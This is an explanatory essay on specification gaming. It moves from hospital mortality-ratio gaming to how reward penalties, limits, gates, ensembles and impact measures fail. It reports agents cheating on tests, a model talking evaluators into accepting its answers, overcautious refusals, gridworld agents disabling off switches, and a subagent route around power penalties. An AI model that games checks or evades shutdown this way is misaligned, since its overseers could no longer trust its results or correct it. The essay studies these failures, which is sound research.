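People also find substitutes for what a rule forbids. Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, a similar one that barely complies very often replaces it. In England, the government set a four-hour limit on waits in hospital emergency departments. According to the London Review of Books' *Rigging the death rate*, waiting times for patients admitted through Stafford Hospital's emergency department in 2007 had an extraordinary peak at 3 hours 50 minutes. Staff were rushing to admit patients within the limit, and sent many to units where the care was even worse.

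The death rate at the same hospital is a case where an adjustment meant to make a measure fairer also made it easier to move. Raw death rates are unfair to hospitals with sicker patients, so researchers at Imperial College London developed the hospital standardised mortality ratio, or HSMR:

$$\text{HSMR}=100\times\frac{\text{actual deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}}$$

They estimated expected deaths from patients' diagnoses, age, sex and other characteristics. They also made an allowance for palliative care, because hospitals can't be expected to save patients admitted for end-of-life care. But hospitals decide which patients to code as palliative, and HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, explains that coding more patients this way increases expected deaths. Suppose that 120 patients die at a hospital where the model predicts 100 deaths, for a ratio of 120. If the hospital recodes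 enough patients to raise the prediction to 125, its ratio falls to 96 with no change in the number of deaths.

In April 2007, a published guide gave Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, a mortality ratio of 127, the fourth worst in the country. The trust responded by investigating how it had coded the deaths, not whether it had cared for the patients properly. Between the last quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008, the share of deaths it coded as palliative rose from zero to 34 percent. Its ratio fell below 100 for the first time since 1997.

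*Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that the 2009 edition of the guide rated the trust the ninth safest in England, while the regulator was calling it "appalling". The trust's death rate for broken hips was 19.87 on a scale where the national average was 100. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* says the trust attributed this figure to better coding.

Use of the palliative code grew across England, from fewer than 400 deaths in April 2004 to more than 1,800 in June 2009, according to Robinson (2010) in *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality*. A similar risk-adjusted index fell by about half over five years, yet the number of hospital deaths hardly changed, from 225,439 in the first year to 222,738 in the last full one. Palliative coding wasn't the only cause, because hospitals were also recording about a third more diagnoses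 per patient, which raises expected deaths too. Robinson worked for CHKS, a commercial rival of the guide's publisher. CHKS had itself advised another trust, Medway, that it was underusing the palliative code, and Medway went from coding no deaths as palliative to coding 40 percent in three months.

Some of the change was probably legitimate. New rules in 2007 let hospitals use the code for more patients, and in some areas dying people have few other places to receive palliative care. Walsall, another trust with a sharp rise, told a public inquiry that its coders had misread an instruction meant to correct earlier underuse. Brian Jarman, who helped to develop the ratio, suspected manipulation at Mid Staffordshire because its coding changed a year after the rules did, just as the regulator announced an investigation. The inquiry found no evidence of an attempt to rig the figures, but it concluded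 that gaming was possible and called for independent audits of the data. Straight Statistics reports that Jarman also offered an innocent explanation for part of the national fall, that hospitals were treating fewer mild cases and so their remaining patients really were sicker.

Canadian data give a better idea of how much the coding mattered. In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox analysed 12.6 million hospital discharges from before and after Canada began publishing the ratios in 2007. The national ratio fell by 8.55 points. When they used several methods to put palliative patients back into the calculation, the ratio fell by at most 6.35 points and may have risen. They estimate that palliative coding accounted for at least a quarter of the fall, but warn that the two versions of the ratio are not directly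 comparable.

Publishing the ratios may not have caused most of the increase in palliative coding. In hospitals with published ratios, the share of patients coded as palliative rose from 1.67 to 3.40 percent. In the other hospitals, which had no published ratio to improve, it rose from 1.78 to 3.18 percent. New national coding guidelines in 2006 or real growth in palliative care could explain an increase in both groups.

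English statisticians have disagreed about what to do with the adjustment for palliative care. Telstra, the company that now produces the ratio, found in *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022) that removing the adjustment made predictions worse for every group of diagnoses. It also tested narrower definitions, such as counting only patients coded as palliative on admission, but trusts still differed about as much in how often they used the code. Telstra recommended keeping the adjustment, although it disadvantaged trusts without their own palliative care team.

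The official NHS indicator does not adjust for palliative care because trusts record it so differently. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2025) give each trust's rate of palliative coding alongside its result. Telstra Health UK later dropped the adjustment from its ratio after an outside review found that the adjustment could introduce bias. Telstra Health UK reports that the new version of the ratio, which includes several other changes, moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band. The ratio now adjusts for frailty and a wider range of existing illnesses, so a hospital can still raise its expected deaths by recording more diagnoses.

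## In what forms can a constraint be added, and how does each fail?

Recoding patients as palliative improved a hospital's mortality ratio because it raised the number of expected deaths, which is the ratio's divisor. How a constraint enters the formula also matters for AI rewards. A designer with a detector for cheating can subtract points when it fires, limit how often it may fire, cancel the reward when it fires, or combine its output with those of other evaluators. Each choice leaves a different way to score well without doing the task.

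### A penalty is a price

The simplest form subtracts a weighted penalty:

$$R' = R - \lambda h$$

Here $h$ measures the unwanted behaviour, such as the number of test files a coding agent edits, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit. An agent that maximises $R'$ will follow the rule only when the total penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain.

Suppose an agent can cheat and be sure of earning 1, or work honestly and earn 1 with probability $q$. A detector catches cheating with probability $d$, and being caught costs $p$. Cheating then earns $1-dp$ on average, so it pays whenever

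$$1 - dp > q$$

If the detector catches half of all cheating and the penalty is 1, cheating earns 0.5 on average. Honest work earns more than that on easy tasks, where $q = 0.6$, but only a fifth as much on hard tasks, where $q = 0.1$. A designer who tested the penalty only on easy tasks would wrongly conclude that it worked.

$dp$ has to be at least 1 to deter cheating on every task, however hard. This detector therefore needs a penalty of at least 2, and one that catches only 1 percent of cheating needs a penalty of at least 100. Large penalties cause trouble when the detector also flags honest work. With a penalty of 3 and a false alarm on 5 percent of honest attempts, an honest attempt at a hard task earns $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$ on average, and cheating earns $-0.5$. Giving up at once earns 0, so it is now the best policy.

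The detection rate can also change during training. If the agent finds a way to cheat that the detector catches only one time in ten, cheating earns 0.7 despite the penalty of 3, which is more than honest work earns even on the easy tasks.

Penalties can work well when $h$ closely tracks the unwanted behaviour. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from language models that had already learned to exploit their reward. They trained a second model to reconstruct that reward from the differences between a model's answers before and after training, then split the reconstructed reward into features. They retrained the language models with a penalty on the features that contributed unusually much to the scores of known hacked answers, such as padding and needless caveats. In a test where they knew the true reward, the proxy had exceeded it by 1.86. Their penalty cut this gap to 0.41,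 while a penalty on length cut it only to 1.32. In another test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, and the model still refused harmful ones. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so it can't be used against an exploit that nobody has seen.

### A limit with a price that adjusts

A designer may not want to put a price on violations at all. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them out of the reward and sets a limit on them instead. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards.) The constrained version adds a cost to each step and asks for

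$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

$J_R$ is the policy's expected reward over an episode, meaning one full attempt at the task. $J_C$ is its expected total cost over an episode, and $b$ is the limit on that cost. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, $J_C$ is the average number of violations per episode. A policy whose $J_C$ exceeds $b$ doesn't qualify, however high its reward.

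Training algorithms often enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is the $\lambda$ of the penalty formula with a rule for updating it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\bigr)$$

The algorithm trains the policy for a while on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, then measures the average cost. If the average is above the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ goes up by an amount that depends on the excess and the step size $\alpha$. If it is below the limit, $\lambda$ comes down, though never below zero. $\lambda$ therefore keeps rising for as long as the policy breaks the limit. Beigi and colleagues compare the multiplier to a thermostat. When they used this adjustable multiplier in place of a fixed penalty, the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same, at 0.45, and they didn't have to choose the penalty's weight by hand.

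The penalty for breaking the limit rises only after the agent has broken it, so violations happen during training. Violations that the cost function misses don't raise the penalty at all.

A limit above zero also works as a budget for cheating. Suppose the limit allows cheating on 5 percent of tasks, and 5 percent of tasks are hard, with $q = 0.1$, while the rest are easy, with $q = 0.6$. Once the expected penalty for cheating passes 0.4, the agent stops cheating on easy tasks. This brings it within the limit, so the penalty stops rising well short of the 0.9 needed to deter cheating on hard tasks, and the agent can keep cheating on all of them.

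### What an average limit allows

A policy that commits 100 violations over 10,000 episodes exactly meets a limit of 0.01 violations per episode, whether all 100 occur in one episode or one occurs in each of 100 episodes. The multiplier responds only to the average, so it treats the two cases alike.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a less extreme case. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, a policy may have a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the limit, although one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. Limiting the average may be enough if the violations are formatting errors, but it is a poor safeguard against deleting a user's files, where a single bad episode can do most of the harm.

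Alternatives include limits on the probability of a high-cost episode and limits that apply at every step, both described in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) adds a limit on the average within each scenario, because a planner can meet a limit on the overall average by never breaking the rule in easy scenarios and breaking it often in a hard one. The table applies each kind of limit to the policy with 100 violations in one episode out of 10,000.

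| Limit | Example | Does the policy comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | At most 0.01 violations per episode | Yes |
| Probability of a bad episode | At most a 0.1% chance of more than 10 violations | Yes, and it still would with a million violations in the bad episode |
| Average within each scenario | At most 0.01 per episode in every listed scenario | No, if the bad episode belongs to a rare scenario on the list |
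| Every step | No violation at any step | No |

Some limits also give less weight to later costs. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) describes one that multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 consecutive violations starting at step 460 add less than 1 to the total.

A limit on every step is the strictest kind of constraint, and a designer can sometimes enforce it without learning. The air mission planner uses a mask, which removes forbidden options before the planner chooses. But the mask covers only the corridor for the strike. Whether a supporting flight enters closed airspace depends on how the mission unfolds, so the planner has to learn from the cost signal to keep those flights out.

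### A gate cancels the reward

A validity check can act as a pass-or-fail gate, which multiplies the reward by 1 if the output passes and by 0 if it fails:

$$R' = g \cdot R, \qquad g \in \{0, 1\}$$

A high enough score elsewhere can make up for a violation under a penalty, but not under a gate, which multiplies the reward $R$ by zero when a check fails. If $R$ can be negative, this can reward failure, because an answer with a reward of −0.8 gets 0 if it fails the check. A failed check should earn the lowest possible reward instead.

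In the cheating example, a gate removes only the 1 that the cheat earned, which is the same as a penalty of 1, so cheating earns $1-d$ on average. If a detector catches 80 percent of cheating, cheating still earns 0.2, twice what honest work earns on a hard task, and the designer can't raise the penalty to compensate. But false alarms can't push the reward for honest work below zero, so they don't make giving up the better choice.

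Any answer that passes the gate earns the full reward, including wrong answers that the verifier accepts. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), even the complete training record doesn't help to detect these errors, because it contains only the verifier's own verdicts. In small simulated decision problems, corrections based on audits reduced hacking and increased the share of correct answers.

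When a judge accepts wrong answers, the obvious response is to make the gate stricter. Yue and Vance (2026) measured one cost of this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. At its ordinary threshold, one judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the answers the models gave before training, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35 percent.

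After training with the stricter judge, one of the models refused to name 98 percent of the capitals of former states that it had known, including that of the Roman Empire, but still named the capitals of present-day countries. The judge had rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states in the training set of 750 questions. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance switched to a more lenient grader and set its verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The model refused 5 percent of such capitals on new questions when all twelve were accepted, and 90 percent when all twelve were rejected. It had not forgotten the refused capitals, since it named 94 percent of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the loss.

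### Taking the lowest of several scores

If one evaluator can be wrong, a designer can use several and count only the lowest score:

$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i$$

This score is no higher than the output deserves as long as at least one evaluator doesn't overrate it. Less strict combinations include the mean, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward when evaluators disagree. Suppose five evaluators score three answers: an honest one that deserves 3 and two exploits that each deserve 2.

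| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploit that one evaluator overrates | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Exploit that all five overrate | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the first exploit above honest work, and the two stricter rules correct this. No rule in the table helps with the second exploit.

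When evaluators only pass or fail an answer, the equivalent of taking the minimum is to require all of them to pass it. If each of five evaluators wrongly passes 10 percent of bad answers, and their errors are independent, only one bad answer in 100,000 gets through. If they all make the same errors, one in ten gets through. The rule also accumulates false alarms, so five independent evaluators that each reject 10 percent of honest answers will together reject 41 percent.

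Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging early results from testing such ensembles on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With the minimum or the variance penalty, they did not see choosing from more answers make the result worse, even when they had mislabelled a quarter of the training data. With the mean, it eventually did on the mislabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

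In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. Using human preference data, they compared reward models that shared their pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) with reward models pretrained separately. Separate pretraining made the errors more varied. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, a single model's picks beat the original model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered little, though taking the minimum did somewhat worse overall than the alternatives.

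Even the separately pretrained ensembles had weaknesses that all their members shared. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which makes a summary harder to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models had learned the same associations from the same data. Training moved the outputs far from that data, where all the reward models made the same mistake. Because they agreed on these outputs, a penalty on disagreement did not discourage them.

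*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that when a designer averages $n$ independently drawn reward models, the result of training approaches what their long-run average would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many models halve it. The ensemble works as hoped if the long-run average equals the true reward, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one the bias favours.

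Different model families can share biases too. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics without an answer key. They asked evaluator models whether each answer was correct, and based the reward on the probability the evaluators gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. In longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write that "the only logical conclusion" was that its answer was correct. Accuracy also collapsed with an ensemble of four evaluators, made up of the model itself and three from other families. It stayed stable when the evaluator was shown the true answer for 10 percent of the questions, and declined only slightly when the share was 1 percent.

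Yue and Vance also tried a majority vote of five judges on the former capitals. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. They got better results from a source of reward with different weaknesses. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. That model refused to name only about one capital in ten, and it scored almost as well on new questions as a model trained with the answer key.

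### Shaping speeds up learning but forbids nothing

Like the targets in CoastRunners, an earlier shaping reward sent an agent round in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the target.

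In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the target gives 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each move towards the target. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so each round trip gains 1, and an agent with unlimited time does better by never arriving. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away, a round trip loses 2, just as it did before the bonus.

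Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the agent already applies to later rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps these additions cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure:

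$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state $s_0$ doesn't depend on the policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the other term disappears if episodes go on indefinitely, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Either way, shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that lacks this form can change which policy is best.

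The same cancellation prevents potential-based shaping from ruling anything out. If a proxy's best policy is an exploit, it is still the best policy after shaping. Suppose a designer gives the state "test files edited" a potential of −1,000. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses 1,000 points when it edits the tests and gets them back when the episode ends, because the final potential is zero. If the designer leaves the final potential at −1,000, the loss is permanent and may deter cheating, but the shaping term becomes an ordinary penalty and the guarantee no longer holds.

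Shaping can change how fast the agent learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the total reward the agent could still earn from each state, which would make learning easy, but a designer who knew that would hardly need to train the agent. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is, so whether it speeds up or slows down learning depends on how good those estimates are. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, although they were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them.

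The guarantee applies only to the best policy, which a limited training run may not reach. Shaping can affect whether the agent finds an exploit before training stops. Extensions of the method also need checking. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one in 2015, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy. The 2022 group's own method gradually reduces the shaping reward, so that by the end of training the agent is learning from the original reward alone.

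## Can one general penalty on side effects replace a list of prohibitions?

Most constraints require someone to name the unwanted behaviour first, and forbidding one harm at a time tends to leave similar harms possible. An impact measure is meant to replace a list of prohibitions by penalising an agent for any change to the world beyond what its task requires. The KL penalty also discourages change in general, but it applies to changes in the model rather than in its surroundings.

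Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the aim with two tasks. One agent has to cross a room, and there is a vase on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only the eggs are necessary. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

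$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent acts. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the designer compares it with, and the deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily a deviation is penalized. Walking through the vase saves only a few seconds, so a moderate penalty deters it, while the reward for an omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

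The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. A poor choice of either can give the agent a new incentive to misbehave.

### Counting the difference

One simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

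Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in a gridworld, a small simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't move it again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The measure therefore gave both pushes the same penalty, and the agent took the shortest path.

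Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent has made harder to reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The deviation is the average loss over all states:

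$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right. Agents with this penalty took the longer path, although their designers had not specifically penalized pushing boxes into corners.

### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent touches the dish. With relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer had eaten it, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the sushi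 was uneaten.

A penalty on side effects can give the agent a reason to prevent changes that people or natural processes would otherwise have made, which is called interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) says an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task reward, it could score higher by acting than by following its default policy, such as doing nothing.

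An inaction baseline avoids the sushi problem because it compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, and in that world the customer eats the sushi anyway. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own good work, which the 2018 paper calls offsetting.

In the gridworld that shows this, a vase moves along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for lifting it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase breaks on step 5 in the baseline, and the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from that baseline. If the agent lifts the vase off on step 2 and leaves it on the floor, the world differs for 19 steps and the agent loses 19 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt on step 4, the vase breaks on step 7, the world matches the baseline again, and the agent loses only 5 points.

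The right-hand column shows a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, the agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase and another if it puts the vase back.

| What the agent does | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts the vase off and leaves it | 50 − 19 = 31 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
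| Lifts it off, then puts it back | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

Lowering the penalty's weight doesn't help with the inaction baseline. The agent has already collected its 50 points, so any penalty makes it better to let the vase break. In the experiments, agents with this baseline and the discounted version of relative reachability put the vase back. With $\gamma_r=1$ they didn't, because lifting the vase was reversible and they had no loss of reachability to offset. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline passed the test.

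These results depend on a good choice of $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the value that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Designers who had such a measure could use it as the reward.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the agent is still able to achieve. A robot that breaks expensive factory equipment becomes worse at many jobs, probably including the one its designers meant to specify. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, therefore tries to keep the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards constant. These auxiliary rewards can be random. The agent receives

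$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there is only one auxiliary reward, and the agent could earn 10 from it after doing nothing but only 6 after breaking a machine. The penalty for breaking the machine is then $0.4\lambda$.

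The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, even though designers rarely mind an agent becoming more capable of doing what they want. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch makes it far more able to earn every reward than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that.

They tested seven agents in five gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, and in the second, without bumping into a person. In the third, it had to let itself be switched off, even though that meant missing the goal. The fourth used the vase on the belt. In the fifth, the agent had to leave alone a pallet on its way to a person.

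| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
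| AUP, without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures mostly follow from the design choices. The starting-state version stopped the pallet, the inaction version put the vase back on the belt, and the version that counted only losses disabled the off switch. Relative reachability failed two tests because it had an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with AUP's design choices, so the table doesn't show that attainable utility is the better measure. Counting gains can also keep the agent from making improvements that people want.

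The auxiliary rewards needed surprisingly little information. The successful agents used 30 random reward functions, but five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities are linked, so protecting some of them protects others. They also suggest choosing the weight without a hidden measure of safety, by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching the goal.

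### Harm that arrives later

The last row of the table shows a weakness of comparing one step at a time. The agent without planning could avoid shutdown by disabling the switch on either of its first two steps, so disabling it on the first seemed to change very little compared with doing nothing. Similarly, an agent that has just dropped a vase from a tall building hasn't broken it yet, and by the time the vase lands, doing nothing wouldn't save it.

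The usual fix is an inaction rollout. It uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent acted now and then did nothing, and compares this with what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The AUP agent that passed all five tests used rollouts up to nine steps long and had a perfect model.

Rollouts still fail to prevent some delayed harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks, an agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase at that point. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. The agent therefore has no incentive to close the door before it leaves.

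*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a worse case, in which a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. "Doing nothing" now means driving on, so a stepwise penalty gives the car no incentive to brake and might penalise braking. A stepwise baseline removes the incentive both to brake, which undoes the effect of accelerating, and to put the vase back on the belt, which undoes the effect of lifting it.

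Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that it continues as long as the task stays done. In the vase example, suppose the agent earns 3 points for each step the vase is off the belt instead of 50 points once. Leaving it on the floor then gives 57 − 19 = 38, while putting it back on step 4 gives 6 − 5 = 1. The designer still doesn't have to list harms, but must describe the finished task correctly.

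The designer also has to define doing nothing if the penalty uses it as the baseline. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty against that baseline, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### What the agent's own abilities leave out

AUP penalizes harm only if it changes what the agent can do. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner accepted that this can't cover everything. Whether it is worse to run over cats or pigeons depends on human values, and a vase breaking on the other side of the planet wouldn't affect the agent's abilities. Turner was more interested in using impact measures to stop a very capable AI from seizing power, and thought this might not require any information about values.

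Stuart Armstrong objects that an agent penalized heavily for becoming more powerful could build a second machine, a subagent, and let that become powerful instead. The agent would program the subagent to help or hinder it whenever it pursued an auxiliary reward, just enough to keep its own measured abilities unchanged. Building the subagent then incurs little or no penalty. With a stepwise baseline, the first agent can do nothing from then on, and its penalty is zero by definition, whatever the subagent does.

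With an inaction baseline, the subagent has to satisfy more conditions, but Armstrong concludes in *Subagents and impact measures* that it would still mostly neutralise AUP's limit on power. Relative reachability holds up better with that baseline because it requires the agent to stay able to reach many states, even after building a subagent. Armstrong later added that an agent could get the same effect without a second machine by restricting its own future actions.

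One reply is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. But this requires defining a subagent, and Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling in a useful direction could serve the same purpose as one. Counting the abilities of everyone in the environment would avoid the need for a definition, but it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

Turner suggested replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward. An agent that builds a powerful subagent becomes better at its task, so the penalty should register the gain. This version no longer protects vases or anything else unrelated to the task. Armstrong also found that the agent could program the subagent so that, at every step, continuing to build it and pausing lead to the same expected task reward, which leaves nothing to penalise. Turner broadly agreed, but expected that a better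 design could deal with the problem, as had happened with earlier objections.

The agents in the gridworlds could only move and push things, so none of them could have tried this. It might be easier for a software agent, which may only need to start another program.

### Larger environments and language-model agents

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues used a related reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable. The exact version avoided every side effect in the gridworlds where they could run it, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled that puzzle and caused about one side effect per episode, while an agent without the extra reward caused three.

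*SafeLife* is a harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. The paper that introduced it, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), said that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife levels with billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced by compressing each view of the game to one number.

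| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells | 28% | Higher |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, where little changed on its own. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty in every task, and usually none when cells appeared at random. Turner and colleagues also couldn't fully explain some of AUP's behavior. AUP performed worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards, although using more had helped in the gridworlds. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving.

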